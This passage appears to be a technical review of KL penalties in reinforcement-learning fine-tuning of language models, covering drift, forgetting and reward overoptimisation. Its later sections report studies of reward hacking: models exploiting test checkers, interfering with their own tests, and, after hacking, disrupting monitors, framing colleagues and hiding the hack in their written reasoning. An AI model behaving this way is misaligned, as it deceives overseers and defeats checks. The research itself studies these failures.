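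This distinction is sensible, but the other evidence doesn't clearly support it. He et al. started from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same distilled family, and accuracy on AIME rose further without the penalty. Their reference was outdated, so the two results are compatible. Both groups agree that an old reference can hold a policy back, but they disagree about whether to replace it or remove it.

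*JustRL* (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA in one continuous run of about 15 days on 32 GPUs, with fixed settings, no KL penalty and no resets. The same settings also worked on a second model of that size. A capable starting model can therefore complete a long run on mathematics without a penalty. However, the run still used clipping, with a raised upper limit, and NVIDIA's wider mix of problems may be harder to train on stably.

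### Resets, decay and no penalty at all

Resetting the reference seems to do more than weaken the penalty indirectly. After i completed stages, the optimum is the same as with a coefficient of β/i and the original reference, as with Kimi K2's moving anchor. But when *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly compared resets with a weaker penalty in RLHF, resets did better.

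A plausible reason is that the coefficient also determines how strongly the penalty resists random movement. After a reset, the full β holds the policy near the good answers it found in the previous stage, whereas the declining schedule uses a coefficient of only β/i to hold it near a much earlier model. In the same paper, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for 1,500 steps in total had a better trade-off between drift and quality when resets were less frequent.

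In verifiable-reward training, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compared β = 0, a fixed β of 0.001, and a β that declined smoothly from 0.001 to 0. The declining β did best. The paper suggests that the penalty prevents degradation early on and hinders training later, but a penalty has the least effect early on, when the policy is still close to the reference. If the advantage is not just variation between single runs, it probably arose in the middle of training.

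Some large runs have no frozen reference. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes training a trillion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0 and learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, on answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Its reasoning stage still restrained updates through IcePop, which masks tokens on which the sampling and training versions of the policy disagree.

In Lambert's OLMo 2 run with no KL penalty (β = 0), the reward climbed over about a million answers, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated instead of growing steadily. At DeepSeek-R1's batch size, a million answers would be nearly 2,000 steps, long enough for almost five reference-model resets. But the terminal agents trained by Ivison and colleagues often collapsed after about 300 steps. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to when a run needs a penalty.

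### Does drift predict forgetting?

Drift matters mainly because a model can lose earlier abilities as it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of theirs.

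Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift, measured as KL(reference ‖ policy) on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. Their widely quoted R² of 0.96, which means that drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, comes from a toy experiment. A small image network learned to classify clothing and handwritten digits, then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of drift and accuracy.

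In the toy experiment, how far the weights moved was a poor predictor of forgetting, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. A low learning rate directly limits how far the weights move but only indirectly limits drift, so it is an imprecise way to prevent forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their smaller models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation between drift and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO training on Countdown moved Llama 3.2 1B by 70.6 nats without lowering its average score on other tasks. Supervised training on MMLU moved Qwen2.5 1.5B by only 3.0 nats but lowered its score on other tasks by 14 points. Drift may predict forgetting well for one new task but poorly across several. If so, no single limit in nats would be safe for all of them.

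### Forgetting with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the reference model (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU or Countdown, and measured accuracy on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

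That exception is important because, even with the penalty, the two largest losses on other tasks came from Llama models trained on IFEval, at 3.4 points for the 8B model and 1.6 for the 1B model. In the other ten combinations of model and task, the loss was below one point. Most of the comparisons therefore had very little forgetting for a penalty to prevent, and the penalty made a difference where there was some.

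The runs were also short. Each made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples in batches of 64 or 128, which is about 190 to 310 updates if batch size is measured in prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the two arms would still match after several thousand updates.

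### Why a policy's own samples favour nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and an outside expert would write a solution that the policy produces once in a million attempts. Supervised training on the expert's solution pulls the policy toward a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from its starting point. Reinforcement learning will almost never sample that solution, so it will strengthen the correct solutions the policy already finds. The policy needs to move only 4.6 nats to produce those solutions every time.

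For a reward of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated policy-gradient steps end at the always-right policy closest to the starting model, even with no penalty in the objective. They treat each step as a move towards the always-right policy closest to the current one, which is the current policy with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. The proof requires each step to fit its target almost exactly. It also requires a family of policies with a convenient geometric shape, which they acknowledge neural networks do not generally have.

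Even in a very simple model, ordinary gradient steps can miss the always-right policy closest to the starting model. In the earlier problem, the starting model gives two correct solutions 0.9% and 0.1% of the time, and the closest always-right policy would keep that 9-to-1 ratio. If the policy has one adjustable score for each solution and one for the wrong answer, plain gradient ascent on the expected reward raises each correct solution's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common solution's share grows. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, the rarer solution makes up only about 0.1% of its correct answers.

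This policy is about 4.6 nats from the starting model, close to the minimum of 4.5 needed for the same success rate. On-policy training can therefore keep drift low and still lose a rare solution, which is consistent with reports that it raises single-attempt accuracy while lowering pass@k.

The theory doesn't easily explain another of Chen and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on answers to MMLU questions sampled from the starting model, keeping only the correct ones. These answers follow exactly the distribution that is closest under the theorem, but the model moved 39.3 nats and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it moved 4.1 nats and lost 0.3 points.

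A target close to the starting model is evidently not enough to limit drift if training overshoots it. Supervised training keeps raising the probability of the same few answers after the model has learned the task, whereas GRPO's reward gradient vanishes once every answer in a group is right. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting from supervised training, so the answers don't always have to come from the latest version of the model.

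### Where that protection fails

On-policy sampling protects a model less when the new behaviour is far from anything it already does. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the second curve started fairly close to its target, reinforcement learning moved it there and left the first almost unchanged. As they increased the distance, training began to damage the old knowledge.

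This complicates NVIDIA's argument about capable starting models. Such a model has more abilities that training could damage, which is a reason to keep the penalty. But it is also more likely to already have some behaviour close to the target, in which case on-policy training should have less need of the penalty to limit drift.

Staying close to the starting model does not protect against a poor training signal. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to explore a scene until it reached a given viewpoint. Supervised training brought its success rate to 24.8%. GRPO then trained the model on its own samples, one turn at a time, with a KL penalty. The success rate fell to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01, so the stronger penalty limited the decline but did not prevent it.

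Shenfeld and colleagues also did not study algorithms that keep generating answers but train on them after the model has changed. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous experiments, such training was unstable without a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and fitted their trade-off curves only to those within two points of the best trade-off. This is a fair way to compare what two methods can achieve, but it leaves out any run that a bad learning rate ruined. The curves therefore show that GRPO without a penalty can learn with little forgetting, but they don't show how often it does.

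### Learning rate, β and run length tested together

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether the penalty's effect depends on the learning rate, in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to operate simple web pages, in 18 runs that varied the learning rate, β, the random seed, the starting model and the clipping limit. The table gives percentage success rates for representative runs that started from the supervised model, which itself succeeded in 49.1% of 55 test episodes. A dash marks a combination that is not in the paper's list of representative runs.

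| Learning rate | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7 | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.1 | – | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33.3 | – | 50.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 49.1 | – |

Training without a penalty did no harm at the two lower learning rates, but it reduced the success rate by about 15 points at 10⁻⁵ and caused it to collapse at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding a penalty kept the success rate near its starting level at both higher rates. This is the clearest evidence that the apparent need for a penalty can depend on the learning rate. Warming up the learning rate and then lowering it also prevented the collapse, without a reference model.

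But the penalty may have protected the agent by stopping it from learning. The run with β = 0.05 had the same outcome as the supervised model in all 55 episodes. These tasks also gave GRPO little to learn from, because the agent succeeded less often when it sampled its actions (32% to 38%) than when it always took the most likely one (49%). On ten other tasks, where sampling did better, the same recipe raised success from 20% to as much as 42%. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on those tasks would better test whether the penalty makes fast learning safe.

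The next table compares experiments that varied at least one of the three quantities and held the others fixed or varied them too.

| Experiment | β | Learning rate | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues, web agent | 0, 0.05 and 0.10 | four values | not part of the grid |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, image network | 0 and 0.1 | 15 values | one or two epochs, with checkpoints |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | 0 and 0.05 | one per model size | two epochs |
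| Meng and colleagues, SimPO on Llama 3 | no reference | three values | not varied |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, DPO | five values | several values | several values |

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the fullest grid for reinforcement learning, but on a tiny image classifier. The DPO search covers all three quantities on a language model, but DPO's β does not penalise the text that the policy generates. None of these experiments tests several values of β at each of several learning rates in reinforcement learning on a language model over thousands of steps. *JustRL* and *Scaling Up RL* report long runs from the same starting model, *JustRL* without a penalty and *Scaling Up RL* with one. Neither compares several learning rates, and their recipes also differ in other ways, such as resets.

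Limited compute is one reason for the gap. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) list eleven design choices for GRPO, including the learning rate and β, and warn that a conventional search over all of them could take too much compute. Their main comparison varies the group size, with two seeds per setting.

A grid that varied only β, the learning rate and run length would be much smaller. If the learning rate stays constant during each run, checkpoints from one long run also provide the results for every shorter run, so three values of β, three learning rates and three seeds would take 27 runs. If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as NVIDIA's training did, the grid would take 432,000 GPU-hours, about five times what Ahrabian and colleagues used for their search.

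## Experiments with a held-back measure of quality

To test whether a KL penalty limits reward hacking, an experimenter needs a proxy reward to train the policy on and a gold reward that the policy never trains on. Both usually rise at first. If the policy then starts exploiting errors in the proxy, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

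Plotting the gold reward against drift shows whether a penalty improves the trade-off between them or only slows training. In the first case, the penalised policy will have a higher gold reward than the unpenalised one at the same drift, or a higher peak. In the second, both policies will follow the same curve, and the penalised one will stop earlier along it.

### The overoptimisation curve

The standard version of this experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then trained against each proxy using PPO, with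 no KL penalty. The gold reward followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL( policy ‖ starting model )

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the constants are:

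| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Gold reward gained, % of the maximum |
|---|---|
| half | 95 |
| equal | 100 |
| double | 92 |
| 4 times | 61 |
| 7.4 times | 0 |

The top of the curve is nearly flat, so stopping at half or double the ideal divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain. But without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run 2.7 times the ideal length would lose the whole gain.

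However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward moves the policy only 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for a similar improvement. More preference data also gave better gold rewards, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data size.

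### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the run level off earlier on the same curve of gold reward against drift, so they compare it to early stopping.

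At the same KL divergence, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but no measurable advantage in gold reward. This is expected if the penalty works as designed. The best policy under a penalty gets the most proxy reward possible for its KL divergence, whereas an unpenalised run also drifts in directions that don't increase the proxy reward. Training to a fixed proxy score would therefore have produced a worse model, as measured by gold reward, with the penalty than without it.

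One reader of *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao's forum post about the paper (under the username leogao), objected that these different proxy rewards mean the two procedures produce different policies, even if their gold rewards match. Another asked Gao whether anyone had quantified the match at equal drift. The paper relies on plotted curves, and a flat-topped curve could hide a modest difference.

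Gao and colleagues warn that they had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also note that PPO's clipping stayed on in the runs without a KL penalty and made the policy drift from the starting model much more slowly. They do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Their experiment therefore compares clipping alone with clipping plus a penalty, and it may not apply to recipes that make one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect.

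Even if early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent at equal drift, they differ in practice. Early stopping works only if someone notices that quality has peaked, while a penalised run levels off by itself, though choosing β well still requires some measure of quality. This difference matters most in long runs. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports runs of up to 20,000 steps on summarisation and helpfulness, with a prompted Gemini model as the held-back judge. Both DPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, needed strong KL regularisation to get their best scores from that judge.

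### SimPO's objective, trained online

SimPO has no such brake, and it still performs well on fixed preference data. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tests whether its success carries over to reinforcement learning. The paper begins by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy:

E{ r(x, y) } + α × H( π_θ(·|x) ), where H(π) = −E{ ln π(y|x) }

The best policy for this objective is exp(r/α)/Z, with no reference model in it. The same steps that turn the KL-penalised objective into DPO then give the loss

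L = −E{ ln σ( α ln π_θ(y_w|x) − α ln π_θ(y_l|x) ) }

This is SimPO without its length normalisation or margin. The paper treats both as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the result agrees with *AlphaDPO*'s description of SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference.

The paper then trains policies online, on their own samples, with the entropy bonus. It uses Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, and GPT-4o-mini judges their summaries against reference summaries. The paper tries six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and compares them with a KL penalty at β = 0.05.

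| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | overoptimised | stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | overoptimised | overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable | overoptimised | stable at 10⁻⁷ |

Models with the KL penalty could be trained at a learning rate at which every model with the entropy bonus failed. At 2.8B parameters, the policies with the entropy bonus never beat the supervised model they started from, even at a twentieth of that learning rate.

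The low learning rate seems to have protected the 1B model. At 10⁻⁷, the model did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero, and that run simply removes the KL penalty. The KL arm ran only at 10⁻⁶, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have helped at the lower rate.

An entropy bonus can reward odd text that a KL penalty would discourage. Suppose the policy starts writing odd 40-token summaries, with an average log-probability per token of −2 under the policy and −7 under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 40 × 5 = 10 from the reward. The entropy bonus, which the paper divides by length, adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and it would add more if the text were less probable under the policy. The entropy bonus rose in runs that overoptimised and fell in stable runs.

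Reversing the bonus's sign, so that the policy received more reward for text to which it assigned high probability, stopped the overoptimisation at 1B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With a coefficient of 0.05, the win rate was competitive with that of the runs using a KL penalty. But no coefficient produced a stable improvement at 2.8B. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 also failed to fix the 2.8B runs with the ordinary bonus.

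The 2.8B model was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one, but this may be partly chance because each setting had only one seed. It also had severe overoptimisation at a KL divergence at which the other two did not. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when trained against the same proxy. The KL divergence that is safe in one setup is evidently a poor guide to what is safe in another.

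### Why fixed data is safer

A preference loss scores only the responses in its dataset, so it does not reward a policy for drifting towards other text that a reward model would overrate. In online training, the policy samples such text, receives a high reward for it and becomes more likely to produce it again.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* suggests that SimPO's fixed margin also partly replaces the reference model. When Pythia 1B was trained with DPO, the reference model's margin, averaged over each batch, stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could be a reasonable substitute. But batch averages hide differences between individual pairs, which a constant margin ignores.

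Training on fixed data only partly protects against overoptimisation. The same paper reports experiments that trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on existing TL;DR pairs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and the model assigned far lower probability to the responses in the dataset. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it performed well. So offline and online training differ partly in how high a learning rate each can use without overoptimising.

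Having a reference model inside the loss does not prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues to results from preference losses such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift from the reference model and win rate, but it did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

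### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

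Suppose that, under the reference model, the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise gives responses with errors above 1,000 raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 attempts, the average proxy reward still rises by at least 10, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Average quality hardly changes because the policy otherwise copies the reference model. With an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is exp(−t), the first policy's divergence would be about 10 nats.

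The theorem generalises this example. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the reference model in the limit. No positive β prevents this, because Z in the formula for the best policy becomes infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

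The theorem also assumes that each token simply extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, and both usually hold for language models. The reward must also be effectively unbounded, so a checker that returns 0 or 1 cannot cause this particular failure.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. A policy trained on its own samples would have trouble finding them, because the reference model in the example produces an error above 1,000 only once in a billion responses. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together during training.

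They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for text that Starling scored too highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search could not cover every possible text.

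Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as β shrinks. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead, probably because errors and quality are not independent.

Suppose a reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Even if those errors have light tails and a mean of zero at every level of quality, selecting for ever higher scores will eventually favour the mediocre responses it overrates. In that case, a KL penalty limits the damage by limiting optimisation, but it does not correct the reward.

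### Does a conservative start help later?

Developers sometimes train a policy with DPO and then continue with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a higher β in the DPO stage led to more reward hacking in the later stage, even though the policy started closer to the reference model. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each result against the average score of three small reward models. The held-back measure was accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the periods when the proxy reward was ahead of accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

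This is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- The paper reports no repeated seeds. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation says little.
- The strength of the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage also rose with β. The experiment therefore can't attribute the difference to the DPO stage.
- The gap between relative proxy reward and relative accuracy was negative most of the time, so by the paper's own definition there was little hacking to measure. In one run it reached −3 million, probably because the program divided by a starting accuracy of almost zero.
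- The proposed mechanism is that a high β narrows the policy's output. The measured entropies were almost the same (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β.

Sahoo and colleagues are right that conservative offline training does not guarantee safe training later, but their data do not establish that it makes hacking worse.

### Better trade-off or slower training?

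Newer experiments found more benefit from the penalty than Gao and colleagues did. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, against a learned reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Every arm used early stopping based on win rate during training. The table gives win rates against reference answers, in per cent.

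| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points compared with unpenalised runs that also stopped early, so it did more than stop runs early.

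Some of that may come from tuning, because the paper searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, and unpenalised runs have no such setting to tune. The unpenalised 0.5B run is also suspicious because its selected checkpoint was no better than the starting model, so training may have gone wrong almost immediately. A lower learning rate might have helped, as it did for Pythia 1B.

Gradient regularisation, in the last row, is a way to limit hacking without a reference model. It penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. The idea is that a hack often depends on exact details, such as unusual formatting, while a good answer can vary without losing its reward. The method needs a second gradient calculation. In one setup, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while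 generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, and the method would not protect against a hack that works over a wide range of answers.

The same paper reports a test on GSM8K in which a small language model scored each answer from 1 to 5. This judge was given the correct answer, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. For comparison, other runs used a rule-based reward for correctness and format. The table shows true accuracy in per cent.

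| | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the judge supplied the reward, the 1.5B model was useful if trained with the penalty and ruined without it. The penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by 8 points when the reward came from rules. This is direct evidence that the penalty's value depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. It is weaker evidence on whether the penalty is needed with early stopping, because accuracy in the unpenalised run with the judge peaked early, and an earlier checkpoint would have avoided much of the damage.

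Resetting the reference model can improve the trade-off between drift and quality. On TL;DR, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure, resets beat a weaker penalty even at comparable drift. Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets. Three of the four models tested improved by 8 to 16 points, and the other was unchanged. But resets need many more gradient steps, and on AlpacaFarm they were no better overall than an ordinary penalty.

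A frozen reference mainly determines how far a policy moves along the overoptimisation curve. It can also raise the curve's peak when the unpenalised run is too unstable to improve gradually, which would explain why the penalty helped in the AlpacaFarm runs but not in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A direct test would compare the best checkpoints with and without a penalty at several learning rates, using the same gold reward.

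## Experiments with verifiers that can be exploited

DAPO and many later recipes dropped the KL penalty partly because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But a checker can still accept wrong answers, and training then rewards them as much as right ones.

### How a wrong answer passes

A checker tests for some sign of a correct answer, which a wrong answer may also show. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives two examples from programming: checkers that run only the tests the model can see, and checkers that accept printed text as evidence that the code works. Either can give full reward to code that does not do the task. If the model's code runs in the same environment as the tests, it may also be able to interfere with them.

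A model can fool a checker without tampering with it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker tested whether the rule labelled each given train correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains would also pass. A stricter checker renamed the trains first, which makes a list fail but leaves a real rule valid.

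Two training runs of Olmo-3-7B, each about 500 steps long, differed only in the checker used for training. In the run with the ordinary checker, scores on both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, only the ordinary checker's score kept rising, and the gap between the two scores reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

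Both runs followed the standard Olmo 3 recipe. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Olmo 3 among the recipes that omit the KL penalty, so β was probably zero. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary RLVR can teach a model to exploit a checker program. However, it has only one run per checker and can't show whether a penalty would have helped. Longer training may make the problem worse. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 32B, used such shortcuts on 13 of 1,000 tasks, compared with none for the earlier model.

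In another open test environment, Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems, with a flaw left in that allowed an answer to interfere with its own test. The prompt did not mention the flaw, and before training the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model found the flaw within about 100 steps. The trained models then hacked 79% of the time.

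A KL penalty could sometimes prevent this, because at the optimum it keeps equally rewarded hacks and honest solutions in the same proportions as before training. If the model initially solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.09% of the time, hacks would make up less than 0.5% of the rewarded answers. If it never solves the problem, every rewarded answer would be a hack.

### Coding tasks with known flaws

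In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the penalty on problems of the second, nearly unsolvable sort. They wanted to reproduce Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to hack its training tasks can go on to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

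The AISI team trained four open models (Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B) on competitive programming problems. They built in three flaws that each let code pass the tests without solving the problem. They described the flaws in the prompt and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points and correct formatting earned 1. The problems were so hard that honest attempts succeeded less than 2% of the time.

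The training objective was DAPO's with a KL penalty added back, with β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to hack with most of these values. The exceptions were one Olmo 32B run, which learned to hack and then stopped, and GPT-OSS 120B, which the team could not get to hack consistently.

A penalty of this size had little chance of preventing the hacking. Suppose the reference model, having been trained on text about the flaws, exploits one of them once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that exploits one every time has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.14 points, while the reward for passing the tests is 4 (before GRPO rescales the advantages). Even at β = 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.69.

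Golechha and colleagues tried β = 0.1 in a further set of Olmo 32B runs that also varied how the prompt described the flaws. Models learned to hack faster and more consistently at lower values of β. The penalty therefore seems to have slowed the hacking, which could protect a short run but not a long one.

Removing the penalty did not guarantee hacking either. In other runs, all at β = 0, the models learned about the flaws from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of from the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the models had both the documents and the prompt, all four hacked. When the prompt didn't mention the flaws, the GPT-OSS models probably tried to exploit them too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior.

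### Behaviour outside the coding tasks

The AISI team then tested the models on four sets of unrelated questions and scenarios. A language model judge counted a response as misaligned only if it showed clear bad intent. The table gives percentages for the most misaligned models trained with the flaws described in the prompt, and for all the models that learned to hack from the documents alone.

| Model | Source of the hack | β | Overall score | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
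|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 0.02 | 4.3 | 2 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 0 | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 0 | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 7B, two seeds | documents | 0 | 12.8 and 10.0 | 4 and 10 | 65 and 39 |
| Olmo 32B, two seeds | documents | 0 | 6.3 and 5.7 | 9 and 15 | 25 and 15 |

The overall scores equal the sum of the four test results divided by six, so they appear to include zeros for two tests that the team dropped. Averaging only the four remaining tests would make the scores 50% higher.

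The team also trained baseline models the same way but with the flaws disabled. Most of the models that hacked when the prompt described the flaws scored above their baseline on disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, though GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed. These baselines used β = 0.02, so comparing them with a model trained at β = 0 mixes the effect of hacking with any effect of the penalty.

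In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its baseline. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone had raised Olmo 32B's misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so hacking was not the only cause.

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of β. The table shows prompted runs that the team picked for their high misalignment, and the two Olmo 7B runs differ by only 0.3 points. In the wider set of Olmo 32B runs, one style of hint led to a score of 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. The penalty may have helped there, but 4.4% was still the third-highest score in the whole set.

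### The penalty changed the written reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before they write code, so a person or a second model can check it for signs of cheating. In the March experiments, Olmo trained without a penalty tended to write about the hack before using it. With β = 0.02, it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem, then used the hack anyway.

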